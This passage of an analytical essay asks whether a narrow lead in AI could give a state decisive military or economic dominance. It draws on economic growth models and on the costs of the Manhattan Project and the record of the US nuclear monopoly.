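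The comparison can't fully separate a weak electrical industry from general poverty, because a poor country would also struggle more with a technology that needs engineers everywhere than with one that needs a few good crews. This hardly matters for the question of narrow leads, since Russia's army suffered from a weak economy in either case. The submarines are harder for sceptics to explain, because a country with a poor industrial base acquired a modern weapon within a few years, which is roughly what believers in a narrow lead expect to happen with AI. Still, the submarines did not save Russia from defeat. Germany's larger submarine campaign did not win the war either, and Ding and Dafoe quote a judgement that British radio intelligence was "the most important single factor" in defeating that campaign.

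A separate problem for the leader is that its technology may spread to rivals. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), also compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. He thinks that if commercial firms drive its development, it may spread quickly to armies around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army can own a dynamo without using electricity widely, so a country with both a strong military and a strong AI industry may keep its lead or extend it. Neither view is encouraging for a state that leads only in AI research, since it would either soon lose its lead, as Horowitz's view implies, or lack the industry to exploit it, as Ding and Dafoe's does.

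Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too late. Electricity was delayed largely because people needed time to redesign factories, train crews and invent the devices that made it useful. An AI system that does engineering work can shorten that process, which electricity could not do. Wei and Solingen raise a similar point in their review, asking whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. But better engineering will do little to overcome resistance from naval officers who fear for their authority.

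### A rival that uses AI everywhere

In an online discussion of AI takeoff, Paul Christiano found it hard to imagine decisive technologies being used so narrowly that world growth did not speed up, and gave this perhaps a 5 per cent chance. He argued that another country could use the same kind of technology throughout its economy and outgrow the narrow user. The narrow user would need a very large lead to make up for this.

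The size of the effect depends on growth rates. Suppose two states start with equal economies and spend the same share on arms. One reserves its AI for research and weapons and grows at 3 per cent a year. The other has slightly worse AI, uses it everywhere and grows at 30 per cent. After three years the second state's military budget is twice the first's, and after ten years it is ten times as large. If broad use brings growth of only 10 per cent, the second state's budget takes more than ten years to reach twice the first's.

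But money may not buy what the second state needs. One reply to Christiano pointed out that the best researchers may be too committed to their own project to leave, and that the projects that already hold most of the world's new chips may refuse to sell them. Releasing a technology can also teach competitors how it works. A state that deploys its AI broadly gains on the narrow user only if releasing a year's worth of research pays for more than a year's worth of new research.

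The objection also assumes that the second state has AI good enough to transform its economy. It is a strong objection if the lead is only a few months, but if the leader secretly held a lead of several years, the second state would have nothing comparable to deploy.

### Force as a combination of inputs

Armed forces need munitions, ships, energy, trained people and transport all at once. A state can have the best craftsmen in the world and still lose because of poor maintenance. The historian Victor Seow, reviewing Ding's book alongside Drezner and colleagues, illustrates this with a Russian story about a craftsman who helps to fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea. After a trip to England, the craftsman tries to warn the tsar that Russian soldiers are cleaning their muskets with brick dust and that the guns will fail when the army needs them, but he dies before the message gets through.

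The same arithmetic that explained how a sector could become 10,000 times cheaper and barely raise GDP can be applied to an army. Take a state with a fixed military budget. One input, say guided munitions, makes up 20 per cent of its costs and becomes 100 times cheaper, while the prices of the other inputs stay the same. The state then divides its budget in the best way it can. If *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between munitions and everything else, its effective force, compared with before, is

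$$F = \left[0.2 \times 0.01^{\,1-\sigma} + 0.8\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With *σ* at 0.5 this is (0.02 + 0.8)<sup>−2</sup>, or about 1.5. With *σ* at 2 it is 20 + 0.8, or about 21. (At exactly 1 the formula needs its limiting value, which is 2.5.)

| Elasticity | Effective force | Quantity of munitions | Spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 12 times | up 22% |
| 1 | 2.5 times | 100 times | unchanged |
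| 2 | 21 times | 480 times | down 95% |

In the top row, even free munitions would raise effective force to only 1.56 times its old level. A rival without the breakthrough could match the 100-fold fall in price by spending 50% more, or by making all its military inputs about a third cheaper. A more productive economy brings that kind of improvement. In the bottom row, the rival would need 21 times the budget, which is more than any plausible difference between large economies would provide.

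Much of the disagreement about narrow leads is therefore about which row a new weapon belongs in. People who expect AI to replace generals, spies and soldiers would put it in the bottom row, while people who expect it to keep needing all of them would put it in the top. The last column gives a rough test. If a weapon belongs in the bottom row, the state that owns it should be able to stop buying nearly everything else.

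A narrow technological lead can replace large forces for some tasks but not for others. One aircraft with an atomic bomb could destroy a city that would otherwise take a fleet of hundreds, but governing the city afterwards would still require a garrison, however many bombs the attacker had.

Who makes the breakthrough also matters. A great power, unlike an AI company, already has ships, bases and trained crews that it can immediately combine with a new input.

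### Winning by growing

A leader could also build the broad economy after it gains the lead. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether this could bring dominance without any fighting. At present, large and small economies grow at broadly similar rates, so their shares of world output change slowly. Davidson argues that AI and robots would let a country turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

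$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, which is why the larger country pulls away.

Suppose one country starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world has 40 per cent and grows at 4 per cent. After ten years the larger economy has 69 per cent of world output. After fifteen it has 86 per cent, and during the seventeenth year it passes 99 per cent. (Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so it has stopped describing anything real.)

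The United States produces about a quarter of world output, far short of the half it would need if the other countries traded with one another. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A 25 per cent share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73 per cent, which is close to his figure. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a tiny share and never came near half. Davidson's other route is more plausible, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

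A country that tried this would have to give up a great deal of trade. The United States would need to rediscover the expertise of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He thinks a government might accept that loss if output were about to double every year, or might separate its economy from the others gradually.

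His greatest doubt is about diffusion to rivals. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of AI they pay to use, and engineers can take apart any robot or chip they buy. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American AI would earn the most by directing workers abroad, such as Germans in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. This is again the problem of complementary inputs, because the AI's owner needs things that other people own.

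Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their export controls on AI chips. This would reduce the leader's GDP at first, because its companies would lose foreign customers. Its GDP would still grow extremely fast by today's standards, but that growth would understate how fast the country was pulling ahead of the others.

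He adds that a country might make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

This would be much harder for a single company. Davidson supposes that the company has $1 trillion of physical capital, against roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and nine months before a competitor catches up with its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in that time. Davidson originally estimated that capital would double once a year just after human-level AI, and at that rate overtaking the world would take nearly nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because by then AI would probably have improved well beyond the human level.

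### RAND's leader and follower

Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models this kind of argument with two competing blocs. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead in AI until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time. Sytsma states that a leader with this advantage could not necessarily force anyone to do anything, so the condition is much weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

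The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower on a logarithmic scale. The main ones are the gap in the quality of AI technology, Δ*x*, and the gap in how widely each bloc uses it, Δ*z*. When there is enough hardware, they change over time according to

$$\frac{d\,\Delta x}{dt} = \phi + \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta z}{dt} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z$$

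Here *φ* and *ξ* are temporary head starts that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. The two *λ* terms are normally negative and represent the follower catching up. The term *β* measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and *ρ* measures how much its use of AI grows as the AI improves. Other terms limit deployment when chips and data centres are scarce, and let a richer bloc buy more of them. The income gap depends on the gaps in technology, deployment and ordinary capital.

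If *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive, the technology gap feeds itself, as it would if AI research sped up AI research. But the leader can pull away without that, as long as hardware is plentiful and

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

For example, suppose each gap would halve every three and a half years if left alone, so that each *λ* is −0.2. The leader still pulls away if *β* and *ρ* are both above 0.2.

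Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points faster a year for two decades. A leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's GDP on AI hardware in one year, using a tenth of its own output. Of the 2,024 runs that reached this point, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing technology gap and took about ten years on average to get there. Nearly all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its extra income in hardware.

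The type of feedback also affected whether the follower could recover. Sytsma tested a strong package of controls on chips and supply chains that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The controls prevented the 100-fold gap in 12 per cent of runs with self-feeding technology and in 93 per cent of runs without it.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so five-eighths of the runs would be expected to have self-feeding technology because of the range alone. The upper limit of 0.5 assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed never leaks to the follower. Sytsma let *β* and *ρ* each range from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured them. Even with the fastest catching-up that Sytsma allows, about two-thirds of random pairs of *β* and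 *ρ* would meet the condition for pulling away when hardware is plentiful. When the blocs diverged without reaching the 100-fold gap, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which removes one of the scarce inputs that sceptics' arguments rely on. However, Sytsma finds that a decisive economic advantage remains possible without that assumption. The model's most useful result is that a leader can increase its lead without self-improving AI if wide use improves the technology and the income from that use pays for hardware. This supports Christiano, because a bloc that hoards AI forgoes both benefits, while they go to the bloc that uses it broadly.

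### How long the contest lasts

Someone who thinks a narrow lead is enough for dominance can accept most of this and answer that it applies only to long contests. Electricity took decades to change armies, and even the fastest route in Sytsma's model takes about ten years to produce a 100-fold gap. If a state could disable its rival's forces in a month, the rival's faster growth would make no difference.

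Combining Christiano's objection with the munitions example gives a rough idea of how short the contest must be. Suppose the leader has the 100-fold breakthrough and grows at 3 per cent a year. Its rival starts with an equal economy, spends the same share on arms and never copies the breakthrough, but grows faster because it uses AI broadly. The rival's larger budget cancels the leader's advantage after this many years:

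| Rival's annual growth | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 years | 46 years |
| 30% | 1.7 years | 13 years |

Forty-six years would be enough time for almost any plan, but hardly any military secrets last that long. Less than two years is barely enough time for a war between great powers, and copying or a larger rival economy would shorten every figure in the table.

The leader cannot decide alone when the conflict ends. A government that loses its fleet or its computer networks in the first month may refuse to surrender, move its factories and keep fighting, which gives its economy time to affect the outcome. To prevent this, the leader would have to force that government to surrender, or stop its factories from working, before its production caught up.

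## How small a share of the economy built the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the best evidence that a state can get a weapon able to end a war quickly without first building a much larger economy, whatever the bomb's later political effects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, the Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. In its most expensive year, it took 1 per cent of US federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP.

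The Congressional Research Service dates that year to 1946, which must be a mistake. The project's official history, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, lists spending month by month, and a reader copied the list into the comments under the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The annual totals are:

| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million |
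| 1943 | $345 million |
| 1944 | $939 million |
| 1945 | $610 million |
| 1946 | $281 million |

American GDP was between $210 billion and $230 billion in each of the last three years, so the 1946 figure is only about 0.12 per cent of GDP. The two ratios also can't both be right for 1946. One per cent of federal spending equals 0.4 per cent of GDP only if the government is spending about 40 per cent of GDP, as it was in 1944 and 1945. By 1946 its share had fallen to about a quarter. Both ratios fit the twelve months from July 1944 to June 1945, when the project spent $857 million, so the 0.4 per cent is about right and only the date is wrong. Even in August 1944, its most expensive month, the project spent at a rate of only about 0.6 per cent of GDP.

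The United States spent more on tanks and on small arms than on the atomic bomb. In 1996 prices, Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the bomb at $20 billion up to August 1945, compared with $64 billion for tanks and $24 billion for rifles and other small arms, not counting ammunition. The whole war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion.

The atomic bomb project was too small a share of the American economy to be noticeable in GDP. Even Congress knew almost nothing about it. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding. The project was still large in absolute terms. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and Wellerstein estimates that about half a million had worked on it by the end of the war.

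### Where the money went

Most of these people built or ran factories. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the costs up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | $103 million | 5% |
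| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | $64 million | 3% |

Oak Ridge was expensive because less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a uranium bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. They didn't know which method would work on a large scale, so they built plants for several at once. Wellerstein explains in *The Manhattan Project* that they ended up running three in sequence. The first raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, the second to 23 per cent and the third to about 84 per cent. At Hanford, reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb, and a chemical plant extracted about 225 grams of it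 from each ton of fuel.

About 73 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and other plant, and 27 per cent on operations. Brookings divides the total by the four devices the project made and gets $5 billion each in 1996 prices, but a fifth device would have cost much less because the factories already existed.

These figures suggest that ideas alone are not enough. From 1939 to 1941 the American government spent about $15 million on fission research. In 1944 the Army spent that much on the bomb every six days. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

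Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on its secrets, so Soviet scientists did not have to work out many of the ideas themselves. But the Soviet Union still had to build uranium and plutonium plants. The historian Alex Wellerstein has seen estimates that it used about 600,000 people to make its bomb, more than the United States used, though the number is rough.

However, research mattered far more than its share of the budget suggests. In the summer of 1944, scientists found that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest bomb design, which fired one piece of bomb material into another. The explosion would start too early and fizzle out. Los Alamos then had to learn how to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly with specially shaped explosives. If Los Alamos had failed, the $390 million spent on Hanford would have produced nothing the Army could use in the war.

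A better way to separate uranium might also have made the factories smaller. The project had largely given up on centrifuges by 1944, but German and Austrian scientists working in the Soviet Union made them practical after the war. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity needed for gaseous diffusion, the method used in Oak Ridge's largest plant. An AI system that was very good at research might similarly find a cheaper process that everyone else had missed. The state would then need much less industry, though someone would still have to build the machines.

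### What other people had already built

The project also depended on much that was not in its budget. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked the records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who managed the Manhattan District, had written that it used one-seventh. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that supplied the power, since Oak Ridge could draw about 12 per cent of its capacity. The agency had been building dams in the region since the 1930s for purposes unrelated to the bomb.

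The bomb project placed a heavier burden on construction. Wellerstein reports an estimate that in 1943 it was using more than half of the Army's construction labour and steel. It could do this because General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had the highest priority of any wartime project. In a rationed economy, a project with that priority can get things that others can't buy at any price, so the bomb's $2 billion cost understates what the rest of the war effort gave up.

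The government also relied on companies that knew how to run large industrial plants. DuPont built and operated Hanford, Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant, and Tennessee Eastman ran the electromagnetic one. Most of the uranium came from the Congo.

The United States also needed an aircraft to deliver the bomb. The B-29 programme cost about $3 billion by Wellerstein's figure, while Nuclear Companion's *How much did the Boeing B-29 Superfortress cost?* estimates $3.7 billion for 3,943 aircraft. FAS's *B-29 Superfortress* says only that the programme "rivaled" the Manhattan Project in size and expense. Not all of this should count as a cost of the bomb, because the Army wanted B-29s for ordinary bombing and had modified only 46 of them for the project by September 1945. But a country with no such aircraft would have had to develop one. It would also have needed a base within range.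 The United States flew the bombers from Tinian, an island it had taken from Japan in 1944.

Adding the entire B-29 programme brings the total to between $5 billion and $6 billion, still no more than 2 per cent of what the United States spent on the war. The weapon was this cheap relative to the war effort only for a country that already had the power stations, the chemical companies and the Pacific fleet.

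### Germany's choice

DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* puts Germany's nuclear research budget at 8 million reichsmarks, about a thousandth of the American cost, and says the work involved fewer than a thousand scientists. The German army reviewed the work in early 1942 and judged a bomb technically feasible, but too expensive, risky and slow for a war it expected to win soon.

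Germany put far more into the V-2, the first ballistic missile, than into its nuclear program. At the January 1944 price of about 100,000 reichsmarks each, the whole nuclear budget would have bought only 80 of the roughly 6,000 V-2s Germany built. The missile gave Germany a remarkable technical lead, since it arrived faster than sound and nobody could shoot it down. But it was so inaccurate that its crews could aim only at a large urban area, and many missiles failed in flight or exploded in the countryside. Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, concludes that it had no strategic effect. Germany launched roughly 3,000 V-2s, each carrying about a ton of explosive, and 300 B-29s could carry the same total weight in a single raid.

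Spending the V-2 money on uranium would probably not have saved Germany either. Neufeld thinks that even with a working reactor and a bomb design, Germany would have been very unlikely to build the huge separation plants under Allied bombing. The Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee were not bombed, and that safety was another thing the project needed but did not have to pay for.

The American decision to build a bomb was not obvious at the time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who led American wartime science, at first doubted that a bomb was worth the effort. British scientists helped to change their minds with calculations that underestimated how much enriched uranium a bomb needed. German scientists had made a more accurate estimate. Fear of a German bomb also influenced the decision. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much without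 credible reports of a German project.

Bush and Conant then recommended a $400 million programme, about a fifth of the eventual cost. By mid-1944, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project was spending $100 million a month and still had no suitable barrier for its gaseous diffusion plant, the most expensive plant it built. Wellerstein thinks a few more months of delay could easily have meant no bomb before the war ended.

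The 0.4 per cent of GDP spent on the atomic bomb is a misleading guide to the price of a decisive weapon, because that programme succeeded and others might not. Suppose one in five such programmes works and nobody can tell beforehand which one. A government that backed all five at once would need 2 per cent of GDP, which is affordable in a major war but a lot to spend in peacetime on projects that will mostly fail.

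### The same bill for a smaller country

The project's share of American GDP was also small because the American economy was so large. Britain's economy was roughly a quarter the size in 1944, so the same spending would have taken about 1.7 per cent of British GDP. Britain was fighting for survival and could have found the money, but labour, steel and safe sites would have been harder to find. The British scientists who studied the question thought building a bomb was feasible for the United States or Germany but a serious risk for wartime Britain. For a country with a fiftieth of American output, spending in the peak year would have taken about a fifth of GDP.

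A poorer state can build a bomb with smaller plants over a longer time, as Pakistan and North Korea later did, though they had the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. The Manhattan Project did nearly all its work in three years, which is still the fastest any country has built one. A state that wants to use a lead before its rivals catch up is spending mainly to get that kind of speed.

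### AI spending by the same measure

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated that a similar effort for AI, at 0.4 per cent of American GDP, would cost about $122 billion a year. They also considered NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme, 0.8 per cent, or $244 billion a year. (The Congressional Research Service's figure for Apollo is 0.4 per cent because it counts only the moon programme.) They estimated that three years of spending at the higher rate could pay for a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of 2027.

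Furman estimates that 2.5 per cent of GDP is going into American data centres, about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Private companies are spending this money without any national project. Only about twenty countries have a GDP as large as that spending.

Furman's figure covers an entire industry, including computers that answer customers' questions or have little to do with AI. Berg and Ho estimated that putting America's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power as it had. If that ratio still holds and AI accounts for most of the spending, the largest developer's share is roughly 0.5 or 0.6 per cent of GDP. This crude estimate suggests that one company may now use about as large a share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did in 1944.

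Unlike Hanford, a data centre has paying customers. If a laboratory used its existing machines to develop a decisive cyber weapon, the extra cost might be tiny, because those customers would have paid for most of the equipment. Counting only the extra cost would understate what the weapon required, just as leaving out the B-29 understates the cost of the atomic bomb.

The physical requirements are also similar. Berg and Ho assume that hardware makes up about 80 per cent of the cost of a computing cluster, close to the share of the Manhattan Project's budget spent on making bomb material. Their largest project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, about 27 times what Oak Ridge used in August 1945 and around 1.5 per cent of American electricity generation. They expect the government could supply this by speeding up power stations that companies already plan to build. Chips would be harder to secure.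 A war over Taiwan might well lead a government to start such a project, but Berg and Ho point out that the war would also make it harder for Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, to supply them.

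## What the American nuclear monopoly did and did not achieve

The United States was the only state with atomic weapons from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey, American output was also still between two and three times Soviet output in 1949. These years are therefore a favorable test of whether a lead in weapons can be turned into dominance, because the United States also had a broad lead in production. Yet during them the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and built its own bomb.

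### Bombs, aircraft and crews

| Year | Bombs, mid-year | Bombs, end of year | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 46 (September) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 30 to 35 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 22 to 35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 30 to 35 (until mid-year) |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | over 120 (January) |

The first column of bombs comes from Avey's chapter and the second from NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*. They probably differ because they count bombs at different times of year. *Independence Mixed with Challenges*, a history of the early Strategic Air Command, dates the figures of 9, 13 and 50 to June, while NRDC counts at the end of each year. In date order, the numbers from both columns rise steadily.

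Strategic Air Command, the American long-range bombing force, could not have used even these few bombs quickly. In January 1948 it had six trained atomic crews. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one bomb. When the Berlin crisis began that March, the only team was in the Pacific preparing for a test. *Independence Mixed with Challenges* doubts that the United States could have assembled 20 bombs in a month.

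The B-29 could not reach Soviet targets from American soil, so the war plans relied on bases in Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa. Even with those bases, Air Force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions (Battle, *Atomic Cowboys*, 2026). The B-36, with a range of 7,200 miles, began to enter service only in June 1948.

The crews were also poorly trained. Strategic Air Command's deputy commander had ordered pilots, navigators and bombardiers to learn one another's jobs, which made them worse at their own. Crews practised in good weather, at lower altitudes than they would use in war, and aimed at special radar reflectors. When General Curtis LeMay took over in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit the target, and over 303 runs the typical miss was 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy its target.

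### What an atomic offensive was supposed to do

Early war plans had little connection to this arsenal. A January 1946 study called for 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine at most. The planners did not know how many bombs existed. Broiler, a 1947 plan, called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities and was based on having at least 100 available. By early 1949, a plan named Trojan required 133 bombs for 70 cities, including eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad.

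The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked a committee of six officers, two from each service, what the Trojan attack would achieve. The committee's report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb reached its target. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. It concluded that the attack would not make the Soviet government give in and would probably strengthen most Soviet people's will to fight. The Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East "would not be seriously impaired", although fuel shortages would weaken it later.

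The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting. The assumption that every bomb would reach its target was also optimistic, since the 1946 study put expected bomber losses at up to 35 per cent. If that share of the bombs had failed to arrive, the United States would have needed about 205 to put 133 on target, more than it had in mid-1949.

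The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. About 30 to 35 of these were in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union. The British estimated in March 1949 that Western forces could muster ten divisions, plus some brigades, against a Soviet attack. American officials thought that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months, or in two according to some analyses. This gave Stalin a way to retaliate without nuclear weapons, because the United States would probably have lost its allies on the continent if it had attacked Moscow.

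American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry from the air, mobilise the American economy and then send an army back into Europe. They thought this would take three years or more. They planned to use atomic bombs in place of fleets of ordinary bombers, but still expected to need ships, soldiers and factories to win the war. They were treating the bomb as closer to the top row of the table in the earlier munitions example than to the bottom row.

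### Japan's surrender

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. How much the bombs contributed to the surrender is still disputed. Japan had already lost its only ally and most of its air and sea power. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history, describes a large undefeated army as Japan's one remaining source of strength. Some American leaders already believed that the right terms could end the war without an invasion.

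Japanese cities had also suffered comparable destruction from ordinary bombs. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) put civilian deaths from nine months of air attack at about 330,000, including those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The firebombing of Tokyo on 9 March killed between 84,000 and 100,000 people, about as many as died immediately at Hiroshima.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who studied the effects of the bombing in Japan, thought that the atomic bombs had not caused the surrender. *Strategic Bombing Survey (Europe)* quotes him as saying that the Japanese government had already decided to surrender when the bombs fell. His claim is probably too strong, since Japan's leaders still disagreed about terms after Hiroshima. Some historians emphasise the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August, which ended Japan's hope that Stalin would mediate. The two bombings and the Soviet declaration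 came within four days, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even if the atomic bombs were decisive against Japan, Japan was already blockaded, without allies and close to defeat, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945.

### Bargaining with the Soviet Union

American officials tried to use the bomb in diplomacy. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly joked to his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov took a hard line to show that the bomb did not intimidate his government.

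The United States then offered to give up its monopoly on certain conditions. According to *Restricted Data* (2013), a committee under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as technical adviser, secretly submitted a plan for international control to the State Department in March 1946, and it soon leaked. The financier Bernard Baruch took a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Soviet negotiators wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The Baruch Plan failed, which ended the best chance of preventing a Soviet bomb without a war.

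The Soviet Union backed down in several disputes. Stalin asked for an occupation zone in northern Japan but accepted Truman's refusal. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed date in March 1946 but left by May. Later that year Stalin dropped his demand for control over the Turkish Straits. The bomb may have contributed to each retreat, but Stalin had other reasons for caution, including a ruined country and American and British support for his neighbours.

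The most serious confrontation came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and water routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. Stalin wanted to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. Truman sent sixty B-29s to Britain. Newspapers took the deployment for a nuclear threat, but none of the planes could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviet leadership probably knew it. B-29s that could carry one did not reach Britain until July 1949, after the crisis was over.

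About 300 American and British cargo planes sustained West Berlin, eventually delivering more than 5,600 tons of coal, food and other supplies a day. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

The bomb had not deterred the blockade, but it may have limited how far the Soviets took it. Soviet forces could have jammed the radar that guided the aircraft, but they did not. Soviet officials kept helping to manage the air routes and allowed a good deal of trade between the Western sectors and the surrounding Soviet zone. Avey admits that little direct evidence links any particular decision during the crisis to the bomb, and he relies instead on what Soviet leaders said about the bomb more generally.

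The American nuclear monopoly alarmed Stalin and gave him a reason to end it as quickly as he could. In public he said that atomic bombs frighten "those with weak nerves" and cannot decide a war. But in private he told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us", and he gave them enormous resources although the economy was struggling. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in its use of force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak.

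### Why states without nuclear weapons resist

Berlin was an early example of a common pattern, in which a state without nuclear weapons defies one that has them. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Iraq ignored American threats in 1990. Avey's *Tempting Fate* counts sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and nineteen in which neither side did. Sixteen is a large number given how few states have ever had nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show how many other wars the weapons prevented.

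Avey finds that leaders of weaker states usually did consider the danger of a nuclear attack, contrary to the explanation that they ignored it because moral norms made one unthinkable. They judged that using the weapon would do its owner more harm than good, and they acted to keep it that way. A nuclear attack may destroy the territory in dispute, kill the people the owner wants to protect, bring in other powers or encourage more countries to build bombs. The gain depends on how much danger the owner is in and whether conventional forces would be enough. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore fight for a limited aim, seek powerful allies and avoid threatening anything the owner would consider vital.

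If this is right, a militarily strong non-nuclear state has to be more careful than a weak one, because it poses the kind of threat that might justify a nuclear attack. Wars under a nuclear monopoly should then mostly involve weak challengers, and they do. The typical gap in output per person between the two sides was three to five times as large in these wars as in wars between non-nuclear states. The fighting did not threaten the nuclear state's survival or its arsenal in any of the sixteen wars, and in ten it took place entirely outside the nuclear state's territory. Some of this may be because most nuclear states are rich and often quarrel with poorer ones. To check, Avey looks at the share of disputes that turned into wars. The share was much higher when the nuclear state was far richer than its opponent, but the results were mixed when he compared military spending per soldier.

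Other researchers whom Avey cites find that nuclear states usually win concessions in crises with non-nuclear opponents. This is compatible with his argument, because winning most crises does not amount to controlling the other country. Nuclear weapons are suited mainly to extreme situations, so even a large arsenal gives a state little control over a rival that avoids creating such situations.

### Inability or restraint

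The United States' failure to dominate the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly has two common explanations. One is that the Air Force could not have delivered enough bombs to matter, which is why Battle calls the monopoly a "paper tiger". The other is that the United States had, or could have had, the means to impose its will and chose not to.

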